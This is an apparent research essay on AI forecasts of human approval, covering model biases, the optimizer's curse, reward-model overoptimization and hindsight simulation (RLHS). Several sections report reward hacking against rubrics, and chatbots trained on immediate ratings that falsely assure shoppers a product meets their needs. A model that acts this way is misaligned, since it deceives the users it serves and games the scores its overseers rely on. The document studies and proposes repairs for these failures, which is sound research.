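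It is unclear where the preference for gains comes from. Training on human ratings might favor cheerful answers, but Marks and Vollberg found the same preference in a base model, Llama 3.1 405B, which has had no such training. They suggest that models could pick it up from ordinary language, in which positive emotion words are more common than negative ones. They treat the base-model result as preliminary because they tested only one base model, with older prompts, and the provider withdrew it before they could test it again.

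The study's main limitation as evidence about predicting approval is that its prompts asked how the model itself would feel about the money, not how a user would feel. A model might report that winning £2 would be wonderful and still correctly predict that most people would care little. Marks and Vollberg suggest testing predictions of users' feelings next.

### A preference for doing nothing

A bias about whether to act could matter more for unprecedented outcomes than a bias about feelings. In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) asked models to make or advise on decisions in moral dilemmas. The first study compared their answers with those of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than people when self-interest conflicted with the common good. When acting would bring more benefit but break a moral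 rule, they leaned further than people toward doing nothing (a stronger *omission bias*). A second study with 490 people found the same bias. It also found that every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", a tendency people didn't show, so rewording a question could change a model's decision even when the physical action stayed the same.

In these dilemmas, the models exaggerated the human omission bias, but the human participants did not share their tendency to say "no". PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that in a further study of everyday dilemmas, the models again showed both biases and the human participants showed neither. So the same bias can be an exaggerated human error in one set of questions and a new error in another.

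The roof, the ring road and the car-free center all require somebody to act, so a model that leans toward inaction would underestimate approval of them compared with leaving the town as it is. Reports from other places could expose this error for the ring road, but not for the roof.

These findings may not apply to town planning, though, because the dilemmas pit a benefit against a moral rule, and a model may be cautious about breaking the rule without being cautious about construction. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, also found that models' moral answers changed when they relabeled the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgments did not hold up. A planner could at least ask the model both whether residents would approve of the roof and whether they would object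 to it, and discard any prediction that depends on the wording.

### What an optimism score measures

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, used paired questions of this kind on 16 models. For each of 60 situations, such as taking an exam, they asked for the probability of success and, separately, for the probability of failure. They scored each pair as

score = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

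and called a positive score optimistic. Fourteen models had positive scores, including GPT-5.4 at +10.0. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had negative ones, at −5.1 and −7.7.

The score is the sum of the two probabilities minus 100, and it detects a tendency to give a high probability to whichever outcome the question names. It doesn't measure optimism in the ordinary sense, because the formula treats success and failure identically. If a model puts a startup's chance of success at 70% and its chance of failure at 45%, the score is +15, and it would still be +15 if the two numbers were swapped. A very optimistic model that said 95% for success and 5% for failure would score 0.

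A model with a score of +10 that predicts 65% approval of the roof might predict 45% disapproval if asked about disapproval instead. The study had no human participants and no real outcomes, so its scores can't show whether models copied or exaggerated a human error.

Its comparison of models before and after assistant training is more informative. This training lowered the score in all five pairs of Qwen models, by 6 to 16 points, and raised it in all four pairs of Llama models, by 15 to 41 points. For two of the Llama pairs, only about 60% of the base model's answers were usable. Even so, the opposite shifts suggest that such training doesn't always push models in the same direction, so a correction that works for one company's model could make another's worse.

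### Do models amplify human bias in general?

In *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) argue that AI is "not merely a mirror, but an amplifier of human bias", and that the bias grows stronger with each generation of models. The article is a commentary, and much of its evidence concerns prejudice about race, gender, dialect and appearance. Its evidence on errors in reasoning and judgment comes partly from Cheung and colleagues. The studies above report more varied results on such errors.

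| Human tendency | What the models did | Relation to the human tendency |
|---|---|---|
| Treating other people's choices as rational | Drew nearly the same inferences (Liu and colleagues) | Copied |
| Common departures from rational preferences | Gave the human answer to three to five of six questions in the most advanced models (Bini and colleagues) | Partly copied |
| Overconfidence | Were far more overconfident (Sun and colleagues) | Enlarged |
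| Preferring inaction in moral dilemmas | Preferred it more strongly (Cheung and colleagues) | Enlarged, or new in everyday dilemmas |
| Choosing gambles against expected value | Predicted that people would mostly follow it (Liu and colleagues) | Replaced by too much rationality |
| Rating equal gains and losses about equally | Rated gains more strongly (Marks and Vollberg) | Replaced |
| Weighing losses about twice as heavily in choices | Weighed them about the same as gains (Marks and Vollberg) | Mostly absent |

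Language models amplify human errors in some of these cases, but not as a general rule. The claim that bias grows with each generation also has a clear exception in the study by Bini and colleagues, where bias shrank on the belief questions. Marin-Llobet and colleagues themselves say that models develop biases absent from their training data, which describes the replaced errors in the table better than the word "amplifier" does.

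The overestimated effects in social science experiments don't belong in the table because GPT-4 exaggerated real differences between groups of participants rather than people's mistakes. If a model exaggerates how much residents will like a warm street, it has made an error that the residents may or may not have made themselves.

### Predicting how satisfied people are

Most of these studies compare models with what people answer or choose. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) instead compares them with how people in particular circumstances rate their own lives. GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B predicted the life satisfaction of 64,000 people in 64 countries from information about each person. The models were off by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average, compared with 1.37 for a standard statistical model.

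The four models exaggerated some differences in satisfaction and understated others. All four exaggerated how much unemployment and poor health reduce satisfaction. People err in the same direction, as when healthy people overestimate the misery of life on dialysis. But the models also underestimated how much income and a sense of freedom matter, and three of them overestimated the value of education. They also understated the differences between countries. After adjustment for income, health and similar factors, countries differed from the United States by between −2.1 and +1.0 points in the real data, while the models mostly predicted differences of no more than half a point.

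Pataranutaporn and colleagues suspected that the models were relying on wording, and tested this with circumstances that no one has experienced. They gave the models made-up research linking one circumstance to high satisfaction and another to low satisfaction. One pair was listening to unicorn voices and having a dinosaur companion. They then asked the models to predict satisfaction in five new circumstances whose wording lay between the two. In GPT, Gemma and Llama, predicted satisfaction changed smoothly as the wording moved from one circumstance towards the other, and the direction reversed when the researchers swapped the made-up findings. Claude's predictions moved the same way, but so slightly that they didn't differ significantly from those of a model given no made-up research.

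This experiment is probably the closest to the roof, because the models had no reports to draw on and had to extrapolate from what they knew. If they do that by similarity of wording, their forecast for the same roof may depend on who writes the description. They might base the forecast on what people say about malls and airports if the roof is described as a "climate-controlled enclosure", and on what people say about botanical gardens if it is described as a "winter garden for the whole town".

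### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have compared a model's forecast, a person's own forecast and that person's later report for the same event. *MindScope* (2024) is one of the few studies to test models for the impact bias by name. Ten models did poorly on its questions, but it did not follow anyone through an event. Pataranutaporn and colleagues had real reports of satisfaction but no human forecasts to compare with the models'.

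Such a study could start with people who are about to go through something, such as a move or a new job. Each person would predict how they will judge it, and the model would predict the same later judgment from the information the person had at the time. Some months later, the researchers would ask the person again. With M for the model's prediction of the later judgment, S for the person's forecast and L for the later judgment itself, they could then fit

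M − L = a + b × (S − L) + remainder

The left side is the model's error, and S − L is the person's. If b is close to 1 and the other terms are small, the model copies people's errors. If b is above 1, it exaggerates them. If b is close to 0 and the model is still often wrong, it makes errors of its own, which appear in a and in the remainder.

This calculation can make the two errors seem related even if the model and the person have nothing in common, because both errors are measured against L. For example, someone who happens to report on a bad day gives a low L, which makes both forecasts look too high. Researchers could avoid this by studying many events and randomly splitting the participants in each event into two halves. They would calculate the average human error from one half and the average model error from the other, so that one person's bad day could not affect both.

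To settle questions that existing studies leave open, the researchers should also ask the model to predict the person's judgment instead of reporting its own feelings, and ask about events both singly and together. They should include events that people underrate, such as talking to strangers, since otherwise a model could look accurate just by making every forecast milder. They should measure experience in more than one way. In Moeck and colleagues' study, the 16-point overestimate of a week's negative feelings shrank to 8 points when forecasts were compared with people's own end-of-week summaries.

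Part of the data already exists in panel surveys. *Asymmetric affective forecasting errors and their correlation with subjective well-being* uses the German Socio-Economic Panel to calculate each person's error in forecasting their own life satisfaction. Researchers could add a model's forecast for each person with little extra work. However, the results would concern life as a whole rather than a particular change, and the model may have been trained on papers about the panel's typical errors. A policy that begins after the model's training ends would be a better test for the town's purposes, provided that researchers record the model's and the residents' forecasts before the policy starts.

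## What choosing the highest prediction does to the errors

An error in a forecast changes what the town builds only if it changes which project scores highest. If the system overestimates approval of every project by 10 points, or doubles every score, the best project still comes first.

Uneven errors are more dangerous because they can change which option ranks first. Suppose the roof is really worth 3 and the ring road 5. A forecast that doubles the roof's value and gets the ring road right puts the roof ahead, 6 to 5. A forecast that doubles both values keeps the ring road ahead, 10 to 6.

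A partial correction can therefore make the choice worse. Suppose residents exaggerate both projects twofold, and the system learns from other towns to halve its forecasts for ring roads. It has no reports about roofs, so it leaves its forecast for the roof at 6. Its forecasts are now more accurate on average, but it builds the roof, which is the worse project.

The errors in human forecasts probably vary with the outcome, since people exaggerate how unhappy a breakup will make them but underestimate how much they will enjoy talking to a stranger. Even uniform exaggeration can make a poor project look better than leaving the town as it is, because residents exaggerate only the project's effects and can judge the current town from experience. Uniform exaggeration also changes what a system learns if its training penalizes departures from its starting point with weight β, because doubling every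 score has the same effect as halving β.

### The optimizer's curse

Choosing the highest forecast leads to disappointment even if the forecasts have no bias. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, give the example of three options that are all worth exactly 0. Each forecast has an independent error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the three forecasts averages 0.85, so anyone who picks it and believes it should expect to be disappointed by that much.

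A short proof in *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) shows that this happens with any number of options. Write v for an option's true value and f for its forecast, and let k be the option with the highest forecast and m the one that is truly best. Then

v(k) − f(k) ≤ v(k) − f(m) ≤ v(m) − f(m)

The first step holds because k has the higher forecast, and the second because m has the higher true value. The last expression averages 0, since the forecasts are unbiased. The first expression, which is the surprise after choosing k, is never larger than the last, so it averages 0 or less. It averages exactly 0 only if the system is certain to choose the best option.

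The disappointment shrinks as the options become easier to tell apart. The table shows three options whose true values are evenly spaced, with the same errors as before.

| Gap between neighboring true values | Average disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

These figures come from a correction that Smith and Winkler published in 2007. The original paper reported a disappointment of only 0.22 for a gap of 1 because of a mistake in their simulation.

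The highest forecast overestimates by more, on average, when there are more options. If the options are equally good and the forecast errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest forecast is too high by an average of about 1.5 standard deviations with 10 options, 2.5 with 100 and 3.2 with 1,000. A planner that writes and scores thousands of town plans is therefore more exposed to this error than a council that considers three.

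The errors in these calculations differ from project to project but are the same for every resident, so polling more people doesn't remove them. The roof comes first in the January survey because residents share a large positive error about it.

### A hundred familiar options and a hundred new ones

The curse is most damaging when some forecasts are much noisier than others. Suppose the true values of a group of options average 0 and have variance τ², and the forecasts add independent errors with variance σ². The forecasts then have variance τ² + σ², of which only τ² reflects real differences between options. If both distributions are normal, the expected true value of an option with forecast f is

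f × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

The fraction is the share of the forecast's variation that is real. Multiplying by it is called *shrinking* the forecast.

The next example has 100 familiar options, such as roads and bus routes, and 100 new ones, such as roof designs. The true values vary equally in both groups, but forecasts for the new options are four times as noisy. The highest of 100 normally distributed forecasts lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, which gives the first two rows of this table.

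| Group | τ | σ | Highest forecast | Real share | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1 | 0.5 | 2.8 | 0.80 | 2.2 |
| New | 1 | 2 | 5.6 | 0.20 | 1.1 |
| New, with more varied true values | 3 | 2 | 9.0 | 0.69 | 6.3 |

A system that picks the highest forecast from the first two groups chooses a new option more than 99% of the time and gets about half the value it could have had. This happens because forecasts for new options have larger errors, so the highest forecast tends to be an overestimate of a new option, even though the forecasts aren't biased toward new options.

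The town can still do better by choosing something new if the new options differ enough in value. In the third row, the forecasts for new options are just as noisy, but the options differ more, so the best ones are much better. The highest forecast for a new option is still almost 3 points too high, but that option is worth nearly three times as much as the best familiar one. With σ at 2, the new options are the better choice when τ is above about 1.5.

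### Repairs and what they need to know

Smith and Winkler recommend shrinking every forecast before comparing them. In the example, this leads to choosing the familiar option when τ is 1 and the new one when τ is 3. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* proves that, if the assumed τ and σ are right, shrinking removes the average disappointment and never makes the choice worse on average.

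The spread of the forecasts gives only the sum τ² + σ², not τ and σ separately. For the new options in the second row, that sum is 5, but it would also be 5 if τ were 2 and σ were 1. The option with the highest forecast, 5.6, would then have an expected result of 4.5 instead of 1.1. Telling the two cases apart requires comparing forecasts with results, and there are no past results for unprecedented outcomes.

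Splitting the January survey in half doesn't solve this, because residents in both halves overestimate the roof by 20 points. With two independent forecasts for each option, the town could choose with one and use the other to estimate the expected value of its choice. That would remove the disappointment, although the choice may still be poor.

Another repair is to subtract a penalty for uncertainty and choose the option with the highest f − λσ, where λ sets how cautious the system is. When τ is 1, the system correctly avoids the new options if λ is above about 1.9. When τ is 3, it correctly accepts them if λ is below about 4.2. A λ between those limits, such as 3, works in both cases, but finding that range required knowing τ and σ.

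In RLHF, researchers often estimate uncertainty by training several reward models separately and seeing how much they disagree. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the usual ways of combining such scores cautiously are versions or approximations of one formula:

cautious score = −β × log(average of e^(−r/β))

The average runs over the plausible scores r. Suppose three reward models give the roof scores of 5, 5 and −1, for a mean of 3. The formula gives about 2.6 when β is 10, 0.1 when β is 1, and −0.9 when β is 0.1. Since β is also the penalty that keeps a system near its starting point, the formula is most pessimistic when that penalty is weakest and the system can optimize hardest. The formula still needs a realistic range of scores, which Hahami and colleagues say ordinary reward models don't provide.

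A system could also choose at random among the good options instead of always taking the top one. In the example, picking at random from the ten new options with the highest forecasts (with τ at 1) yields less, about 0.8 compared with 1.1 for the top option, because with normal errors a higher forecast always means a higher expected value. Random choice helps when the highest forecasts may be misleading. If a hidden flaw gives one design the top forecast but a true value of −20, a system choosing at random from the top ten selects that design one time in ten instead of every time. The average result is still about −1.3, so the town would need a larger pool, and how large depends on how common and severe such flaws are.

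Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study this danger for a very capable agent that maximizes a fixed score for outcomes. They assume that aimless behavior is fairly safe, since a robot with random controls just falls over, while pursuing an arbitrary goal with great competence is disastrous. They prove that the score must then carry at least this much information about what people want if the average result is to stay above a safety threshold:

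bits needed ≥ D / p

Here p is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome. D grows as the results of pursuing an arbitrary goal get worse. The formula divides by p because knowing one safe outcome is little use if the agent can't reach it, so the score must also identify safe alternatives. With a threshold of 0.5, a value of 0.01 for pursuing an arbitrary goal and a p of one in a million, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits. A choice between two options conveys at most one bit, so providing that much information would take at least about 2.3 million comparisons.

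The theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of another. Marklund and colleagues extend it to clusters of outcomes with identical values, but they still assume the clusters are independent of each other. Approval of different outcomes is often related, since residents who hate stale air will hate it in a mall, a greenhouse or a roofed town. The true requirement could therefore be far lower than the theorem implies. The result is more relevant to a planner that can search a vast space of futures than to a choice among three projects, where it has little bearing.

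Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. For any limit on how much information a score can carry, however small, there is a score within that limit that improves on aimless behavior if the agent optimizes it gently enough. The proof doesn't show how gently, so someone still has to judge how far to trust the score.

### Over-optimizing a reward model

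Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a system is optimized for a learned score. They used a large reward model in place of human raters because human ratings would have cost too much. They trained smaller reward models on its labels and optimized a language model's answers against the smaller models. As optimization continued, the smaller models' scores kept rising, but the large model's score rose and then fell.

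When they optimized by generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest score, known as *best-of-n*, the large model's score followed

gain = d × (a − b × d)

Here d measures how far the selected answers have moved from what the language model would normally write, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls to zero at d = a/b. Larger reward models and more training data gave better results, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly did better than guessing.

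Gao and colleagues derive the same shrinking formula and point out that under it the true value keeps rising with the forecast, only more slowly, so the optimizer's curse can't explain the fall. They attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those the reward model learned from. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. For a planner, the shrinking formula describes ordinary noise in forecasts of roads and bus routes, but the forecast for a roof may no longer track its true value.

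In these experiments, penalizing the system for moving away from its starting point acted like stopping the training early. It didn't produce better answers at the same distance from that point, although Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on their settings.

Later studies found the same rise and fall with *rubrics*, lists of criteria that a second model checks one by one. In a medical experiment reported in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the true score on a benchmark outside the training data peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score used for training kept rising to 72%. In a science experiment, the true score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

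Accurate grading doesn't prevent this if the criteria are incomplete. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a model before and after training on medical questions, with GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 as judges. The judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they didn't. The rubric rewarded completeness and penalized padding and factual errors too little.

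More data helps, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the 2022 design with a 70-billion-parameter reference model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40%. The same pattern held, with a slightly looser fit, when they added enough noise to change a third of the labels.

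Aouad and colleagues conclude that optimizing a reward model is much like picking from random draws with noisy information about which is larger. Smith and Winkler described the same situation. In Aouad and colleagues' mathematical model, options have independent values, so the expected value of an option that appears in no comparison stays at the average regardless of the data. Real reward models can do better by using similarities between options, but how much better depends on whether those similarities are relevant to the options' value.

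In most of these experiments, another model supplied the judgments treated as true. Gao and colleagues note that their design leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. In the town's case, residents' mistakes about life under the roof would add to the errors measured in these experiments.

### Errors near the top

Average accuracy is a poor guide to how a reward model will perform under optimization, because the system hardly ever picks outcomes with low scores. Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1. The system then picks an outcome in the top tenth of scores 63% of the time and one in the bottom half less than 1% of the time, so a reward model could rank the bottom half backwards and do almost no harm.

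In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculated how different patterns of reward model error affect results. If the reward model ranks the best tenth of answers correctly and gets the rest wrong, results approach the best possible under moderate optimization. If it ranks the best answers in reverse, results look acceptable at first and then collapse. They then tried to make rubrics better at distinguishing the best answers by having a language model look for differences between answers that were already excellent. On health questions, a model trained with a rubric refined on one pair of merely good answers beat a stronger reference model 22.4% of the time. Refining the rubric on four varied pairs of excellent answers raised this to 34.4%.

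The town can't use this method for later approval of the roof because there is no excellent roof to learn from, whereas it could visit excellent roads and compare them.

Whether a large error does harm also depends on how the system searches. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyze training that gradually makes high-scoring answers more likely. They prove, in a simplified setting, that errors in scoring answers the system would almost never give have little effect on the result. Scoring a mediocre answer too low can even help, because training is then less likely to get stuck on it.

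This protection depends on the search being gradual. A language model that drafts town plans might propose a roof once in a million attempts, so an inflated score for roofs would hardly matter in ordinary training. But a planner that ranks every conceivable project would find the inflated score at once.

### Reward models on unfamiliar inputs

Reward models lose accuracy when the answers or topics change. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes their ability to generalize as very limited. In one experiment it reports, some kinds of reward model lost up to 7% of their accuracy just because a different language model had written the answers.

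Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tested whether penalizing unfamiliar answers helps. Using only school math problems, they trained a small network to predict a reward model's internal response to ordinary answers. The network predicts poorly on unusual answers, so the size of its error can measure unfamiliarity. They then had a language model write up to 512 candidate answers to each question and selected one by the reward model's score, by the penalty, or by both. Each cell shows the percentage of selected answers that were correct, first at the number of candidates where it was highest and then at 512.

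| Selection by | School math | Harder math | Other reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
| Reward model and penalty | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |
| Penalty only | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

On the reasoning questions furthest from school math, choosing the highest-scoring of 512 answers gave very bad results, and the penalty prevented much of the damage. But on both unfamiliar sets, the best method was to ignore the reward model and take the most ordinary-looking answer. That works when ordinary answers are fairly often correct. A planner that followed the same rule would choose whichever project most resembled past ones, so it would never build the roof, even if the new options were as varied as in the third row of the earlier table and the best of them was worth far more than any road.

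*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reports an even larger benefit, with 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking, in which a system gets high scores without serving the true goal. The experiments used simple grid worlds, where researchers can check every score against the true goal.

Uncertainty estimates are themselves unreliable on new inputs. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared four common methods and found that none was consistently best. Improvements shrank as models got larger, which the paper attributes to the larger models' overconfidence. It didn't test the methods during training, when a system searches for weak points. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) reports that its own method recognized unfamiliar inputs, but two others gave about the same uncertainty for every domain.

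According to *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026), a system that maximizes the average score of several reward models quickly finds answers that some of them overrate. A penalty for disagreement between the models would catch those answers, but not answers that all of them overrate. If every reward model learned from the same January survey, they could all give the roof 65%, and the estimated σ would be close to 0 while the real error was 20 points.

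A more relevant estimate of σ would be the spread of the errors people made about outcomes that were once unprecedented. Ten such cases would be enough to estimate σ to within about a quarter of its value if the roof belonged to the same population as those ten. Whether it does is a matter of judgment that the data can't settle, and the recorded cases would mostly be projects that somebody thought promising enough to build.

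## Asking for approval after the outcome is known

The repairs described so far all use answers that people give before they know the outcome, as residents do in the January survey. Another repair is to ask people to rate a result after they have seen it. They no longer have to forecast the result, so a system can't earn a better rating by making the forecast more cheerful.

### Why early ratings reward optimism

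Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution. Buying one that has it is worth 1 to her, buying one that lacks it is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. The shop's chatbot knows that the set she is looking at has a 30% chance of being 8K. If she believes the chance is p, she expects the purchase to be worth

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

If the chatbot answers honestly, p is 0.3 and she expects the set to be worth −0.4, so she buys nothing and ends up with 0. If the chatbot assures her that the set is 8K, p rises to 1, so she expects a value of 1, buys the set and gives the chatbot a top rating.

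That value of 1 is what Liang and colleagues call the conversation's foresight value, because it depends on what she believes. Its hindsight value is −0.4, because the real chance is still 30%. Training on the early rating favors the false assurance by 1 point, while training on the hindsight value favors honesty by 0.4. The chatbot could also earn a high early rating honestly by finding her a better television, but only if the shop stocks one, whereas it can always make a false claim.

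A planner that writes the descriptions residents vote on has the same incentive. It could raise approval of the roof by designing a better one, which takes years of engineering, or by deleting the sentence about condensation. Training could lead it to delete the sentence without any intention to deceive.

### Rating a simulated result

Waiting for real results is slow, and deliberately exposing people to bad ones is unethical. Liang and colleagues therefore simulate the results, in a method they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS). The chatbot gives advice and a user decides what to do. A *world model*, which predicts what happens next, then simulates the result of that decision. An evaluator rates the conversation only after seeing this result.

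The main tests of the method used a simulated marketplace. In each conversation, a shop offered three versions of a product, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot could see a table of the features, some marked as unspecified, but the customer had to ask about them. Each customer had one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution. The customer's true utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the required feature. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid.

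All the training ratings came from Llama-3.1-70B, a language model from Meta that served as the customer, the evaluator and the world model. It produced 10,000 comparisons for training in each setting. The chatbots were smaller Llama models. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction rescaled to run from −1 to 1. Of the two training methods, PPO uses a separate reward model and DPO learns directly from the comparisons.

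| Training method and ratings | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, hindsight ratings | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO, immediate ratings | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, hindsight ratings | 0.35 | 0.18 |

An average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something without the one feature they needed, yet they were almost perfectly satisfied when they rated the chatbot. Hindsight ratings lowered satisfaction but raised average utility to 0.18. That is still modest, but even a perfect chatbot would have averaged less than 1, because in some conversations no product met the requirement.

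Immediate ratings again raised satisfaction while lowering utility when restaurants and online courses replaced products. Some of the damage carried over to unrelated tasks. Llama-3-8B's accuracy at recognizing made-up answers to general questions fell from 57% to 50% after training on immediate ratings in the marketplace alone, but was 58% after training with hindsight. *Machine Bullshit* (2025), which tested models on the marketplace data and on 2,400 other scenarios, also found that RLHF made models more indifferent to whether their statements were true.

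### The study with 200 people

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people. Half used the version trained on immediate ratings (RLHF), and half used the version trained with hindsight (RLHS). Each participant received a requirement, asked the chatbot about three products, decided whether to buy one, and then rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers learned whether their product met the requirement, and participants gave a second rating. Buyers then chose whether to keep or return the product, and the researchers counted returns as regret.

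| | RLHF | RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings differ by 0.05, about a third of the standard error for a comparison of this size. A company that compared the two chatbots by these ratings would have found no reason to prefer either, although one led to almost three times as much regret. Immediate ratings were correlated with how well the purchase served people who used the RLHS chatbot, but there was no detectable correlation among people who used the RLHF chatbot.

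This is good evidence that training on simulated ratings can produce a chatbot that serves real people better, at least for this task. Liang and colleagues also checked directly whether the simulated evaluator judged as people do. In each of ten scenarios, thirty people talked to two shops' chatbots and chose the shop they preferred, and the language model agreed with the majority every time. Ten scenarios is a small sample, though. A model that agreed with the majority only 74% of the time would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of matching it in all ten. Majorities also hide disagreement between individuals, which matters when a town has to decide something for everyone.

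### What hindsight leaves out

Participants who bought nothing received no further information. When a chatbot talks someone out of a good purchase, they never find out what they missed, so their second rating can't reflect the loss. The same problem arises on a larger scale in a town, where residents can come to regret a roof they built but can't report how much they would have loved one they rejected.

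Even buyers may learn too little to judge the advice they got. In one failure that Liang and colleagues report, a simulated customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot mentioned only the $950 one, and the customer bought it. Since it had the right racks, the customer couldn't tell from the purchase that they had overpaid by $180. The chatbot had been trained with *partial hindsight*, in which evaluators learn nothing about the products the customer didn't buy. In *oracle hindsight*, evaluators get the full information.

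*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that evaluators compare a decision with what else could have happened. They may prefer a decision that would have worked out well in most circumstances to a riskier one that happened to turn out better. If so, people who rate a decision in hindsight are judging partly the decision and partly its result. Simulation has an advantage over waiting here, because it can show residents the same town with a roof and with a ring road, while in reality they will see only one of them.

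### Correcting facts is not correcting feelings

In the study, hindsight meant learning whether a product met a stated requirement. This corrects factual errors, but the study could hardly have revealed evaluative errors, where people misjudge what they will value, because the researchers assigned the requirements and nobody took a television home. A real buyer might get the 8K set she asked for and find after a month that she never notices the resolution. Telling her on the day of purchase that the set is 8K would only reinforce her mistaken expectation that she would value it.

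The residents' forecast for the roof is 20 points too high. Suppose 8 of those points come from factual errors, such as underestimating the heating bill, and 12 from errors about how they will feel. A perfect simulation of the facts would lower approval from 65% to 57%, but later approval would still be 45%. Residents who watched five simulated years in an hour would know more about the roof, but their answer would still be stated approval, because they would have to guess how they would judge it after living there. An hour of looking at the roof might also worsen focalism.

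The world model could also simulate feelings, so that a resident might read that by the third winter she no longer noticed the warmth and missed the rain. If the prediction were right, this could correct an evaluative error. But her rating would then depend on a language model's forecast of her feelings, including any errors in it. She might also not believe the forecast, as people in Walsh and Ayton's study discounted patients' reports of their own happiness.

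The study also doesn't show that a world model can simulate something that has never happened. The marketplace simulator had to work out whether a product had a feature, and a table written by the researchers contained the answer. Engineers could check a simulation of the roof's air flow against physics and smaller buildings, but they would have no such check on whether teenagers would move away or neighbors would quarrel over a thermostat that the whole town shares. Liang and colleagues say that long, complex chains of events will need more adaptive kinds of simulation.

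### Does a wrong simulator still remove the incentive to mislead?

Liang and colleagues argue that their method works even with an inaccurate simulator, because the simulator's errors don't depend on what the chatbot tells the customer, so the chatbot gains nothing by distorting the customer's expectations. When they replaced the 70-billion-parameter simulator with the chatbot's own 7-billion-parameter model, which simulated results less accurately, true utility after PPO training fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. This was still far above the −0.71 from training on immediate ratings.

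The argument correctly rules out one way to mislead people, because the chatbot can't improve the simulated result by praising a television after the customer has chosen it. But the chatbot still influences which television the customer chooses, and the simulator may be wrong about some televisions and right about others.

Suppose television A is worth 0.8 to a customer and television B is worth 0.5, but the simulator estimates 0.8 for A and 0.9 for B. A chatbot that steers the customer to B then gets 0.1 more reward than one that steers her to A. A customer who knew the facts would choose A, so if the chatbot has accurate information, training rewards it for misrepresenting it. If the chatbot makes the same mistake as the simulator, it can recommend B sincerely, but the customer is no better off. Hindsight simulation therefore removes the incentive to oversell every product, but training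 still rewards the chatbot for selling products the simulator overrates.

As with raters' errors, random mistakes in the simulator probably do little harm across thousands of conversations, but consistent mistakes are harmful. If the simulator overestimates later approval of roofs by 20 points, training will reward a planner for persuading residents to build a roof, just as it would if a survey had the same error.

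The conversation can also affect the rating directly. In RLHS, the evaluator considers both the simulated result and the earlier conversation, so a charming chatbot might get a better rating than a blunt one for the same result. The formal definition of hindsight value doesn't include this effect. Liang and colleagues suggest keeping the conversation out of the simulator's prompt, but that doesn't prevent the effect.

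Their mathematical result concerns how far into the future evaluators need to see, and it doesn't cover an inaccurate simulator. Suppose each year counts γ times as much as the year before, and evaluators have seen the first n years of two options. The years they haven't seen can then change the difference in total value by at most

γⁿ × the largest possible difference

If γ is 0.9, this is 59% of the largest possible difference after five years and 12% after twenty. So in the worst case, for something as durable as a roof, a survey after five years could miss more than half of what matters, even if every answer were accurate.

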